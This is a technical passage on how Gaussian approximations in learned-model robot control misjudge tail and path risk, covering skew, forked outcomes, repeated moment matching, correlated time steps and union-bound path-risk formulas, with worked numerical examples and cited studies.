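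where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The correction changes sign at $k=1$. With positive skew, the Gaussian understates the risk at limits more than about one standard deviation above the mean and overstates it at closer ones. Below the mean the correction has the opposite sign, so the Gaussian overstates the risk at distant limits. For the braking robot $\gamma$ is 0.59, and the corrected risk of crossing the line is 0.36%, much closer to the exact 0.49%.

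The skewness also shows how straight the dynamics need to be. If a smooth function $f$ transforms a Gaussian input with standard deviation $\sigma$, then to first order

$$\gamma\approx 3\,\frac{\sigma f''}{f'},$$

with both derivatives taken at the mean. The ratio $\sigma f''/f'$ is the fraction by which the slope changes over one standard deviation of the input. To keep the error in a 5% violation probability below a tenth of its value, the slope may change by about 6% per standard deviation. For a probability of 0.1% the allowance is about 0.7%, and for one in a million it is 0.2%. Dynamics that are nearly linear for one risk level can therefore be badly curved for another. These figures are for one variable and one step without noise. Independent Gaussian noise dilutes the skew, so a noisy system tolerates more curvature.

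Moment matching works well when the dynamics are close enough to linear over the spread of the state. Polymenakos and colleagues show this with a Gaussian process whose predictions stay almost exactly Gaussian over ten steps, starting from a variance of 0.01. Nearly all of 100 sampled trajectories stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted mean. This supports the 95% band, but 100 trajectories are too few to test a risk of one in a thousand.

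Moment matching and linearization can agree and still both underestimate tail risk, so their agreement is not a reliable check. Hewing and colleagues explain that the two methods give similar predictions when the second derivatives of the model's mean and variance are small over the input distribution. In their one-step example, however, the predictions were similar even though the true distribution was visibly non-Gaussian. For the braking robot, linearization gives a 0.06% risk of crossing the line and moment matching gives 0.09%, while the true risk is 0.49%.

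One way to correct the margin is to use higher moments. *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control* (2026) uses them to approximate the confidence boundary directly, on the grounds that a constraint built from the mean and covariance is inadequate for clearly non-Gaussian states. A few extra moments can describe a skewed distribution with one peak, but they help less when the distribution splits into separate peaks.

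### Forks

In some systems, a small difference at a critical point can greatly change the trajectory, such as when a wheel either grips or slips, or a gripper either catches an object's edge or misses it. *GP-SUM. Gaussian Processes Filtering of non-Gaussian Beliefs* (2017) describes this in robotic manipulation, where noise can determine whether objects make contact or separate, and whether they stick or slide. It cites earlier experiments that pushed objects a few centimetres across a flat surface. For some pushes the final positions fell into separate groups, and for others they formed a ring. The mean of a ring lies in its empty centre, so a Gaussian fitted to those positions has its highest density where the object hardly ever ends up.

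The effect on a risk estimate is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a robot's sideways error is normal around 0 cm in 99% of runs. In the other 1% a wheel slips, and the error is normal around 10 cm. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The overall mean is 0.1 cm, and the variance is

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{within each group}}+\underbrace{0.99\times 0.01\times 10^2}_{\text{between the groups}}=1.99 .$$

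Moment matching therefore gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.41 cm. It accounts for the slip only by making the whole distribution wider. The table compares the violation risk under this Gaussian with the true risk for several positions of the limit.

| Limit | True risk | Moment-matched risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.033 | 0.089 | 2.7 times too high |
| 3 cm | 0.011 | 0.020 | 1.8 times too high |
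| 4 cm | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 3.5 times too low |
| 6 cm | 0.010 | 0.000014 | about 700 times too low |
| 8 cm | 0.0098 | 0.00000001 | about 900,000 times too low |

With a limit of 3 cm, the Gaussian's extra width makes it overstate the risk. At 8 cm the true risk is nearly 1%, because almost every run with a slip crosses the limit, while the Gaussian gives about 1 in 100 million. The true and Gaussian risks are equal at a limit of about 3.4 cm. Whether the Gaussian overstates or understates the risk therefore depends on the limit, so any claim that the approximation is conservative for this system must specify the limit.

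Moving an obstacle from 4 cm to 8 cm away barely changes the true risk, because few trajectories land between those distances, but the Gaussian estimate falls by a factor of about 270,000. Extra clearance reduces the risk only if it extends beyond the second group. Otherwise, an engineer has to make slips less likely.

The Gaussian estimate understates the risk by a larger factor when the fork is rarer, because a rare branch adds little to the variance even when it accounts for almost all of the risk. If the wheel slips in 0.1% of runs, the true risk at 8 cm falls to about 1 in 1,000. The variance falls to 1.10, which lowers the Gaussian estimate to about 1 in 80 trillion.

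Moment matching at least includes the branch in the variance. Linearization and sigma points can miss it entirely. Suppose the wheel slips only when the floor is more than 2.33 standard deviations slicker than the mean, which happens in 1% of runs. Linearization uses only the tangent at the mean, where the wheel doesn't slip. The outer two of the three sigma points in the earlier braking example lie 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, so they miss the slip too. Both methods would give a standard deviation of 1 cm and a negligible risk at 8 cm.

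This reasoning applies only if the learned model represents the fork. If a recorded variable such as speed or contact angle determines which branch the system takes, a flexible model can learn the switch, and the error arises in propagation. If the cause is missing from the state, the data contain occasional jumps at apparently identical inputs. An ordinary Gaussian process can treat these only as noise, so even its one-step prediction is a widened Gaussian. This error is in the model, so a better propagation method cannot recover the branch. According to *Bayesian Learning for Control in Multimodal Dynamical Systems*, a doctoral thesis, learning-based controllers typically assume a single mode of behaviour and cannot correctly identify systems with several. The thesis combines several Gaussian processes and learns how the system switches between them.

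Engineers sometimes use a Gaussian even when they know the outcomes split. *MASTO* (Shrivastava and Oguri, 2026) plans routes between the Earth and the Moon for a spacecraft whose thruster can fail and recover at random times. It uses a known physical model, not a learned one. At each step the thruster either works or gives no thrust, so the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with linearized dynamics, the distribution is a mixture with one Gaussian for each history.

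One constraint in this problem requires the commanded thrust to stay below the engine's maximum with a stated probability. Shrivastava and Oguri previously enforced it with a Chebyshev bound, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and covariance, but found it too conservative. For three thrust components and a 1% chance of violation, the standard Chebyshev bound requires a margin of 17.3 standard deviations, while a Gaussian requires 3.4. They switched to a moment-matched Gaussian, arguing that there are only two modes and the thruster is very likely to stay in the working one.

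That argument supports the Gaussian more near the centre of the distribution than in its tail. The feedback controller commands extra thrust when the spacecraft is off course, so the largest commands probably come just after an outage. When outages are unlikely, the post-outage branch is rare, and the covariance then provides the least information about it. Shrivastava and Oguri report that their simulated transfers respected the chance constraints over a range of outages. This is evidence that the approximation was adequate for those missions at the chosen risk levels, but it does not show that the Gaussian is safe for rare branches in general.

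### Stable regions that some trajectories escape

Feedback usually makes a Gaussian fit better. A controller that corrects deviations keeps trajectories close together, and most smooth dynamics are nearly linear over a narrow spread. This helps explain why a Gaussian fitted the trajectories of PILCO's simulated double pendulum poorly at first, but fitted them well once PILCO had learned a good controller. Deisenroth and colleagues conclude that learning good controllers goes "hand in hand with good Gaussian approximations".

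Another experiment in the same paper shows the limit of this argument. PILCO learned to balance a simulated robotic unicycle with twelve state variables and limited motor torque. The researchers tested the finished controller 1,000 times from random starting positions, with tilt angles up to about 30 degrees at two standard deviations. After 1.2 seconds, the unicycle was either very close to upright or had fallen. About 93% of the runs succeeded, ending in the stable region that the controller had created around upright. In some of the others, the motors were too weak to recover from the starting position. A single Gaussian describes the balanced runs well but describes the full set of 1,000 poorly.

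Polymenakos and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional system to isolate this effect. Its next state is

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(x)\,x^4, & |x|<1,\\ x, & |x|\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

Inside the interval from −1 to 1, each step pulls the state rapidly toward zero. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. A state outside the interval never moves. The researchers trained a Gaussian process on data from this system and started it from Gaussian distributions with variances from 0.1 to 0.6. For each starting variance, they compared 100 sampled trajectories with the two-standard-deviation band predicted by moment matching.

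With a small starting variance, almost all trajectories converged to zero. As the variance grew, more of them started outside the interval and stayed there, but the moment-matched band still shrank around zero and left out trajectories that a 95% band should have contained. The paper's proposed guaranteed bound widened with the starting variance and continued to contain them.

The error is easy to calculate if the map is known exactly and there is no noise. Suppose the forbidden region is $|x|\ge 1$ and the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.1. The boundary is then 3.16 standard deviations from the mean on each side, so the probability of starting in the forbidden region is 0.0016. No trajectory crosses the boundary, so the true risk stays at 0.0016 at every later step.

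After one step the mean is still zero, by symmetry. The variance has one part from inside the interval and one from outside:

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)]=\mathbb E\big[x^8;\,|x|<1\big]+\mathbb E\big[x^2;\,|x|\ge1\big]=0.0068+0.0019=0.0087 .$$

In this notation, each average counts only the states that satisfy the condition after the semicolon. The standard deviation is 0.093, so the boundary is 10.7 standard deviations from the mean. The Gaussian estimate of the risk is $7\times10^{-27}$, more than 23 orders of magnitude below the true value. Because the mean and variance are exact, the entire error comes from assuming that the distribution is Gaussian.

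An ordinary calibration test would miss this. With a starting variance of 0.1, the two-standard-deviation band contains about 96% of the trajectories after one step, so it passes as a 95% band. By the same calculation, coverage drops below 95% only when the starting variance exceeds about 0.16. At that variance, 1.2% of the trajectories start outside the interval, while the risk computed from the Gaussian is about 1 in 8 million.

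The system is artificial, and few real machines have such a sharp boundary between recovery and permanent failure. But the unicycle comes close, as does any robot that can correct a small stumble but cannot get up after a fall. In these systems, most trajectories become more predictable over time. Their shrinking spread dominates the covariance, and the drop in variance looks like a drop in risk even if the number of failures has not changed.

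### What repeated replacement discards

Moment matching is exact only for a Gaussian input, so each time a Gaussian replaces the predicted distribution, it adds error to later steps. In *Numerical Quadrature for Probabilistic Policy Search*, Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) point out that the computed moments are already wrong after two steps and typically drift further from the true ones.

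In the system of Polymenakos and colleagues, losing the tail at one step makes the variance far too small at the next. After one exact step from a starting variance of 0.1, most of the probability is in a narrow spike around zero, and two small pieces remain beyond −1 and 1. The Gaussian that replaces this distribution has practically no probability beyond those points, so the next step pulls almost everything toward zero, and moment matching gives a standard deviation of 0.0008. The true standard deviation after two steps is 0.051, because the two outer pieces are still there.

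A larger starting variance makes the loss more gradual. With a variance of 0.6, about a fifth of the trajectories start outside the interval and stay there. The calculation below again uses the known map without noise.

| Steps | True probability of being outside | Moment-matched probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 19.7% | about 1 in 100 billion |

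Each replacement moves some of the outer probability back inside the interval, where the next step pulls it toward zero. After one step, the estimate is too low by about a third, which many engineers would accept. After four steps, the estimated failure rate is practically zero, while the true rate is one in five. A one-step test of the approximation therefore gives little assurance about a long rollout.

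Vinogradska and colleagues found a similar drift in a more familiar problem, the mountain car. A car in a valley has to reach a point on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly from some starting positions. They started with a Gaussian distribution centred on the right-hand slope and compared predictions 30 steps later with 100,000 simulated samples. The samples were clearly non-Gaussian, and moment matching predicted a Gaussian far from them, with the wrong mean and covariance.

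Their alternative, numerical quadrature, represents the state distribution as a weighted sum of many Gaussians at fixed points in the state space. Each step changes the weights, so the sum can keep groups of states separate. After 30 steps, its prediction closely resembled the samples. Both methods used the same dynamics, so the large error came from forcing the distribution into one Gaussian.

The choice of method also affected the learned policies. The researchers took a grid of starting states for the mountain car, learned one policy from each starting region with each method, and tested each policy with 100 sampled rollouts. The policies learned with quadrature reached the target more reliably. Training and testing used the same learned model, so errors in that model cannot explain the difference. But the test measured distance from the target and did not include a rare safety violation.

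Vinogradska and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian is suitable only when the state distribution has low variance, and that this condition usually fails during learning. Low variance is a useful guide for smooth dynamics, but what counts as low depends on the system. A spread of a few centimetres may count as low on an open floor but not beside the edge of a step.

### When the Gaussian is too cautious

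Polymenakos and colleagues write that Gaussian approximations "tend to underestimate uncertainty", while Deisenroth and colleagues call moment matching typically conservative. Experiments support neither claim as a general rule. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) compares a controller that propagates a single Gaussian with one that propagates a weighted sum of Gaussians. Both controllers used the exact dynamics, so model error did not affect the comparison. In each task, both ran on the same 20 sequences of random disturbances and had to satisfy the constraints with 99% probability at each step.

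In one task, two controllers, one using a single-Gaussian approximation and the other a mixture, had to steer a point through two swirling flows while avoiding two elliptical obstacles. With Gaussian noise, neither hit an obstacle, but the single-Gaussian controller was too cautious. It took a long detour, and its average cost was 57% higher. When the noise was instead a mixture that pushed the point left or right with equal probability, the single-Gaussian controller violated the constraints and the mixture controller did not.

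The dynamics are a more likely cause of the violations than the two-sided noise. They switch from one flow to the other at a vertical line, which can send nearby trajectories in different directions. The noise cannot explain the violations by itself, because for a single draw, a Gaussian with the same variance requires a slightly larger margin at the 1% level than the true distribution does. The controllers also approximate the curved obstacles, so the experiment does not isolate a single cause.

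In the other task, a robot had to drive as close as possible to a line without crossing it. With Gaussian noise, the two controllers performed almost identically. The researchers then used noise that moved the robot 0.1 units toward the line 80% of the time and 0.4 units away from it 20% of the time, plus a small Gaussian disturbance. The single-Gaussian controller stayed farther from the line and never crossed it. The mixture controller came closer and achieved a lower cost, but it sometimes crossed.

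The Gaussian controller was cautious because the large, rare movements were away from the line but widened the Gaussian on both sides. For one draw of this noise, a 1% risk of crossing requires a margin of 0.17 units, while a Gaussian with the same variance requires 0.47. If the rare movements had been toward the line, the Gaussian's symmetry could have made the controller unsafe. The mixture controller's crossings show that a more detailed distribution does not guarantee a safer result. That controller represented the distribution at each step with only three points, and its formal guarantees require enough components and cover a plan carried out without replanning.

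Step-by-step propagation can also make the Gaussian too wide, which is a separate problem from its shape. Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control*, studied this problem with a simple model of a system and a Gaussian process that learned the model's errors. The conventional approach, which they took from Hewing and colleagues, learns the error after one step and propagates it through the horizon. Their alternative trains a separate Gaussian process for each prediction length, so one predicts the error after three steps directly and another predicts it after eight.

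They measured the difference on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end. The controller's estimate of the rod's length could be wrong by up to 10%, and its measurements were noisy. Over eight steps of 0.1 seconds, the conventional approach overestimated the standard deviation of the angle by an average factor of 14.9, and that of the rotation speed by 16.4. With separate models, the factors were 1.06 and 1.23. The nominal 95% intervals from the separate models were narrower but still contained 95.9% of the outcomes, so the narrowing did not come from ignoring real uncertainty.

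Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri attribute the excess to compounding the one-step covariance over the horizon. Measurement noise may well contribute. A sensor error affects only one reading, but fitting a one-step model to noisy readings can include that error in the process noise. Propagation then adds it again at every step, and an upright pendulum amplifies each addition. The unknown rod length is a separate issue because it stays fixed throughout a run, so its effects are correlated between steps.

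In a simulated lane change, the controller had to keep the car inside a moving collision-free zone, which it narrowed on each side by a margin for prediction error. With conventional propagation, it found a plan at every step for the first 1.5 seconds. When it then tried to plan three half-second steps ahead, the margin for the third step was wider than the zone, so no position satisfied the constraint and the controller could no longer follow the route. With separate models, the controller completed the manoeuvre.

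Rejecting every plan as too risky can itself be unsafe, because a car in the middle of a lane change still has to do something, and the calculation doesn't show which action is least dangerous. The researchers also note that conventional propagation was adequate in several other cases and failed when the collision-free zone was small. They did not measure the overestimate for the vehicle, so the factors of 14.9 and 16.4 apply only to the pendulum.

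Each of the separate models takes the whole planned sequence of actions as input, so the data needed grows quickly with the horizon. Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri limited the data needed by training only on realistic lane changes, which makes the predictions less reliable for an emergency swerve. Each model also still predicts a Gaussian. It can correct a width that is fifteen times too large, but a rare skid would still be hidden in the variance, as the wheel slip was.

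## Errors from treating time steps as independent

Gaussian propagation can give a badly wrong risk even when every state distribution is exactly Gaussian. A learned model's errors tend to persist from one step to the next, but standard propagation treats them as independent, so errors that should accumulate partly cancel and the reported risk is usually too low. The common formulas for combining the risks at each step into a risk for the whole path also ignore the dependence between violations at different steps, which usually makes the total too high.

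### Why redrawn errors cancel

Suppose the floor's friction is unknown, so the predicted distance the warehouse robot moves in each step has a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. The friction is the same in every step, so the error is too, and after 50 steps the standard deviation of the robot's predicted position is $50 \times 0.2 = 10$ cm. A rollout that instead draws a new error at every step gives a standard deviation of only $0.2\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ cm.

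A Gaussian process contains the information needed to avoid this mistake. Its uncertainty about the function at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ has the covariance

$$c(z,z')=k(z,z')-k_z^\top(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}k_{z'} .$$

When the two inputs are the same, this is the variance $s^2(z)$. When they are close together it is usually almost as large, because a function that is higher than predicted at one point is probably higher nearby too. A rollout that visits $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ therefore has model errors with the covariance matrix on the left, but step-by-step propagation uses the one on the right:

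$$\begin{bmatrix}s^2(z_0)&c(z_0,z_1)&c(z_0,z_2)\\c(z_1,z_0)&s^2(z_1)&c(z_1,z_2)\\c(z_2,z_0)&c(z_2,z_1)&s^2(z_2)\end{bmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{bmatrix}s^2(z_0)&0&0\\0&s^2(z_1)&0\\0&0&s^2(z_2)\end{bmatrix}.$$

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the assumption of independent time steps as a block-diagonal approximation. When the state has several components, each diagonal block of the covariance matrix holds the covariances at one time step, and every entry that links different time steps is zero. Process noise adds to the diagonal with or without this approximation, because it is drawn independently at each step.

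Exact moment matching has the same flaw. Its update includes a covariance between the current state and the next change, but only the part that comes from the slope of the mean prediction, such as a faster robot losing more speed to drag. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) shows that the update omits a second part. The same unknown function produced both the current state and the next change, so the two are correlated even after accounting for that slope.

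The assumption that time steps are independent is widespread. Scampicchio and colleagues note that iterating a one-step model implicitly neglects correlations between non-consecutive states, and the 2026 reactor controller in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* still iterates its model this way. Hewing and colleagues point out that theoretical work often relies on this assumption, including the analysis in which Polymenakos and colleagues derived a guaranteed bound for moment matching.

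### Four systems that look alike after one step

Hewing and colleagues simulated four simple systems to show the effect. In each, the next state is 0.95 times the current one plus noise with a variance of 1, and an unknown quantity $\theta$ alters either an offset or the gain. The systems differ in how often $\theta$ changes.

| What is unknown | $\theta$ drawn once per run | $\theta$ redrawn at every step |
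|---|---|---|
| Offset | $0.95x_t+\theta$ | $0.95x_t+\theta_t$ |
| Gain | $(0.95+\theta)\,x_t$ | $(0.95+\theta_t)\,x_t$ |

Each system stands in for a Gaussian process. The fixed offset corresponds to a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 10, so the model's error is nearly the same at all nearby states. The redrawn offset corresponds to a length scale of 0.1, so even states a short distance apart have unrelated errors. For a single prediction, the two systems in each row have the same mean and variance, so a one-step test cannot distinguish them.

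In 20,000 simulated trajectories of each system, the spread after many steps was much larger when $\theta$ stayed fixed than when it changed at every step. Propagation under the independence assumption predicts the same spread for both systems, which is correct when $\theta$ changes at every step but far too narrow when it stays fixed.

### A limit rated at 1 in 1,000

The offset system is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the offset has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the state starts at 0. A fixed offset pushes the state toward a resting value of $\theta/(1-0.95)=20\theta$, which has a standard deviation of 10. The long-run variances are

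$$\underbrace{\frac{0.5^2}{(1-0.95)^2}+\frac{1}{1-0.95^2}}_{\text{fixed offset}}=110.3,\qquad \underbrace{\frac{0.5^2+1}{1-0.95^2}}_{\text{redrawn offset}}=12.8 .$$

The state's standard deviation is 10.5 with a fixed offset and 3.58 with independent errors. An engineer who assumes independence and wants a 1 in 1,000 risk of exceeding the limit at this step sets the limit at $3.09\times3.58=11.1$. With a fixed offset, that limit is only 1.05 standard deviations from the mean, so the state exceeds it with probability 14.6%, or about 1 in 7. Both distributions are exactly Gaussian and the system is linear, so curvature and forks do not contribute to this error.

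The table gives the result when the engineer sets the limit for each step separately, always at a nominal 1 in 1,000.

| Step | Standard deviation, redrawn offset | Standard deviation, fixed offset | True step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 4.76 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 3.34 | 7.08 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 3.57 | 9.77 | 12.9% |
| Long run | 3.58 | 10.5 | 14.6% |

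The estimate is exact at the first step but only about a tenth of the true value at the fifth. The error extends beyond the tail, since in the long run a nominal 95% band contains the state only about half the time.

The figure of 1 in 7 is an average over all the offsets consistent with the data, but each machine has only one offset. If that offset is 0, the long-run risk at each step is about 0.03%. If it is 0.5, one standard deviation above the mean, the risk is 37%, and at two standard deviations a violation is almost certain. Repeated test runs on one machine sample the noise many times, but they all share the same offset. A hundred runs without a violation are therefore good evidence about that machine, but they do not show that the model's uncertainty was right.

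Treating time steps as independent can also overstate the spread. If $a$ is the factor that multiplies the state at each step, here 0.95, a fixed offset contributes $(1+a)/(1-a)$ times as much long-run variance as one redrawn at each step. That ratio is 39 for $a=0.95$ and 3 for $a=0.5$. For $a=-0.5$ it is one third, because the effect of each offset changes sign at every step, so repeated equal offsets partly cancel. Most physical systems change little between closely spaced time steps, which puts $a$ near 1, where assuming independence understates the spread most.

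### Shorter time steps make it worse

Ridderbusch and colleagues found the same problem in models that predict a rate of change, which a numerical solver turns into a trajectory by taking many small steps. Their simplest example is $\dot x=-rx+B$, where $r$ is a known decay rate and $B$ is an unknown constant with variance $\beta$. The state settles at $B/r$, so its true long-run variance is $\beta/r^2$. If the solver takes steps of length $h$ and treats the state and the model as independent, the long-run variance is instead

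$$\frac{\beta}{r^2}\cdot\frac{rh}{2-rh}.$$

With $r=1$ per second, a step of 0.1 seconds gives 5.3% of the true variance and a step of 0.01 seconds gives 0.5%. The reported model uncertainty approaches zero as the step shrinks, even though a smaller step normally makes a numerical method more accurate. Each redrawn error adds a variance proportional to $h^2$, and the number of steps per second grows as $1/h$, so the total shrinks in proportion to $h$.

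The researchers warn that earlier multi-step predictions with moment matching have probably understated uncertainty by treating time steps as independent. They make this claim more cautiously for models that learn the next state directly, as most robot models do. Faster sampling also gives denser data, which reduces model uncertainty and might partly hide the effect.

### Keeping one function throughout a rollout

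The most direct remedy is to make each rollout consistent with a single function. Hewing and colleagues do this by adding each sampled step to the data before drawing the next one. In the offset example, suppose the first draw moves the state from 0 to 2. That is weak evidence of a positive offset, so the expected offset rises from 0 to 0.4 and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The next state then has mean $0.95\times2+0.4=2.3$ and variance 1.2, whereas independent sampling would give 1.9 and 1.25. This small adjustment recurs at every step and moves each rollout toward its own resting value.

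This procedure samples from the exact trajectory distribution that the Gaussian process implies, and Hewing and colleagues use it as the ground truth for their comparisons. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster alternative, whose computation grows only linearly, writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as cosines with random frequencies, and draws the weights once per rollout. Ten basis functions gave results almost indistinguishable from the exact ones in the four example systems, although complex problems typically need hundreds or a few thousand. An ensemble can also keep the sampled dynamics consistent across steps by using the same network throughout each rollout.

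Their third method needs no sampling. It linearizes the model along the mean trajectory but keeps the full covariance matrix:

$$X\sim\mathcal N\big(M,\;A\,(C+\sigma_w^2I)\,A^\top\big).$$

Here $X$ stacks the states at all time steps, $M$ stacks their predicted means, $C$ contains the covariances $c(z_i,z_j)$ along the mean trajectory, and $A$ contains products of the model's slopes, which describe how an error at one step affects later ones. The computation grows with the square of the horizon instead of linearly. For the offset systems, the result was almost perfect.

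Linearization with the full covariance can underestimate tail risk when the gain is unknown, because it evaluates the uncertainty only along the mean trajectory. As the mean approaches zero, so does the estimated effect of a wrong gain. Suppose the state starts at 10 and is multiplied at each step by a Gaussian gain with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05, with no noise and a limit of 20. If the gain is fixed, the state is beyond the limit at step 50 whenever the gain exceeds 1.014, which has a probability of 10%. Redrawing the gain at every step gives a probability below one in a quadrillion, since a long run of high gains is very unlikely. Linearization with the full covariance restores the correlation between steps, but this is not enough because the distribution of the state is far from Gaussian. It gives a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 2.0, which still places the limit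 more than nine standard deviations above the mean.

Ridderbusch and colleagues developed a related method for continuous time that approximates the function by a straight line at each step and carries forward the covariance between the state and the model error. They tested it on a Gaussian process fitted to nine data points, using 5,000 sampled functions as the reference. The method matched the sampled spread closely, underestimating it slightly. Moment matching that treated steps as independent was substantially off, and it got worse with smaller steps. So far, the new method handles only one state variable. Near an unstable point, where the sampled trajectories split into two groups, its single Gaussian followed only one group.

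Sampling consistent functions is harder inside a controller, because the optimizer keeps changing the plan and needs each function's value at new inputs. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) solves this by storing every value already drawn and conditioning later draws on the stored values, so each sample remains one function throughout the optimization. The method samples each function's slopes jointly with its values, since the optimizer needs both, and runs the samples in parallel on a graphics processor.

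In a follow-up paper, *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) work out how many sampled functions are enough. They start from the probability $q$ that one sampled function lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere. All $N$ samples miss with probability $(1-q)^N$, so a large enough $N$ makes at least one close match very likely. They then widen each sampled trajectory to allow for the tolerance and the noise, and with high probability the resulting region contains the real trajectory. For a simulated pendulum, 70 functions were enough for 99.9% confidence. That confidence depends on a known bound on how complex the true function is, which the proof needs, and on $q$, which they estimated in the experiments by counting samples.

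Their comparison on a simulated lane change shows that treating steps as independent can also produce too much caution. An earlier method computed an ellipse containing every possible next state. It let the unknown function take its worst value at each step separately, even if no single function could take all those values. Errors redrawn at random can cancel, but these worst-case errors added up, so the ellipses grew exponentially and became extremely conservative within 14 steps. The sampled functions gave a usable region for the full 51-step manoeuvre.

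### From step risks to a path risk

Correct step risks $p_1,\ldots,p_T$ fix the path risk only within limits, such as the 0.1% to 5% for 50 steps at 0.1% each:

$$\max_t p_t\;\le\;\Pr(\text{at least one violation})\;\le\;\sum_t p_t .$$

The upper limit comes from Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) lists several planning methods that use this limit as their estimate.

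Another common formula multiplies the probabilities of being safe at each step, which is correct if violations at different steps are independent. For the same 50 steps it gives a risk of $1-0.999^{50}=4.9\%$, almost the same as the sum. Unlike the sum, this formula can underestimate the risk. If a robot hits a wall at step 1 in half of all runs and at step 2 in the other half, every run ends in a collision, but the formula gives a risk of 75%.

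Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured how far such formulas can be from the true collision risk. They planned paths around obstacles for simulated robots with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, aiming for a 1% risk of collision along each path. A feedback controller kept each robot near its path. They estimated the true risk by simulating whole trajectories, using importance sampling to make collisions more frequent. The table gives averages over 400 planning runs for two of the systems.

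| Robot | True path risk | Sum | Product | Conditional product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, commands set velocity | 1.01% | 22.67% | 20.35% | 2.04% |
| Three dimensions, commands set acceleration | 0.66% | 12.26% | 11.68% | 0.59% |

The sum and the product were about 20 times too high in both cases. Since the systems were linear and the noise Gaussian, the excess came mainly from how the formulas combined the steps. A robot that drifts into an obstacle usually stays there for several steps, and the formulas count that one collision again at each step.

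The *conditional product* replaces each step's probability of being safe with the probability of being safe given that all earlier steps were safe. This would be exact if those probabilities could be computed. The version that Janson and colleagues tested removes the part of the Gaussian that lies inside an obstacle and fits a new Gaussian to the rest, which is not Gaussian. It also ignores collisions between waypoints, the points along the path where the method checks for collisions. These errors can have opposite signs, which is why the estimate was twice the true risk in one system and slightly below it in the other. The shortfall is small compared with the variation between runs, but the formula does not guarantee an estimate at or above the true risk.

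### Why more waypoints do not help

Suppose a drone hovers beside a wall for five seconds and at each instant has a 0.1% probability of touching it. The true probability that the drone touches the wall at some point during those five seconds depends on the drone and the wind, not on how often the software checks.

| Checks per second | Number of checks | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5% | 4.9% |
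| 100 | 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 500% | 99.3% |

A drone touching the wall at one millisecond is almost certainly still touching it at the next, so the second check reveals little additional risk, but both formulas count it as a separate chance of collision. Janson and colleagues prove that for any fixed path in their setting, as the number of waypoints increases, the sum grows without limit and the product formula's estimate approaches 100%. With enough waypoints, a planner using either formula would reject every path. Using fewer waypoints reduces the double counting but misses collisions between them.

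Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, avoid this dilemma by counting only the first violation in each rollout. A rollout can have only one first violation, so these events cannot overlap and their probabilities add up exactly:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation})=\sum_t\Pr(\text{first violation at step }t).$$

Frey and colleagues apply this idea to the intervals between time points, estimating the probability of entering the forbidden region during each one. Their method becomes more accurate as the intervals get shorter. The hard part is describing the states of rollouts that are still safe, because removing the failures truncates the distribution. They use a conservative approximation of this truncated distribution rather than fitting a Gaussian to it.

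It is also possible to tighten Boole's inequality with the probabilities that two steps are both in violation. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, test several such bounds, including a simple one that uses only neighbouring steps:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation})\le\sum_t p_t-\sum_{t\ge2}\Pr(\text{violation at both }t-1\text{ and }t).$$

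If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% risk of violation, adding the risks gives an upper bound of 5% on the probability of any violation during the rollout. If a violating rollout also has a 90% chance of still being in violation one step later, subtracting the overlap between consecutive steps lowers the bound to $5\%-49\times0.09\%=0.59\%$.

On 100 planned paths, Boole's inequality had a mean absolute error of 40.59% relative to 100,000 simulations per path. The neighbouring-step bound reduced this to 10.25%, and *Hunter's bound*, which is found by searching for the best set of pairs to subtract, reduced it to 8.63%. The simulations took 47 seconds per path, Hunter's bound 2.4 seconds, and the neighbouring-step bound 0.18 seconds. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) extends the approach to continuous time.

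These bounds need the covariance between states at different times, which ordinary Gaussian propagation does not keep. Patil and Tanaka compute it exactly for linear systems with known dynamics. For a learned model, the full-covariance linearization of Hewing and colleagues approximates it, but only accurately where the linearization itself is accurate.

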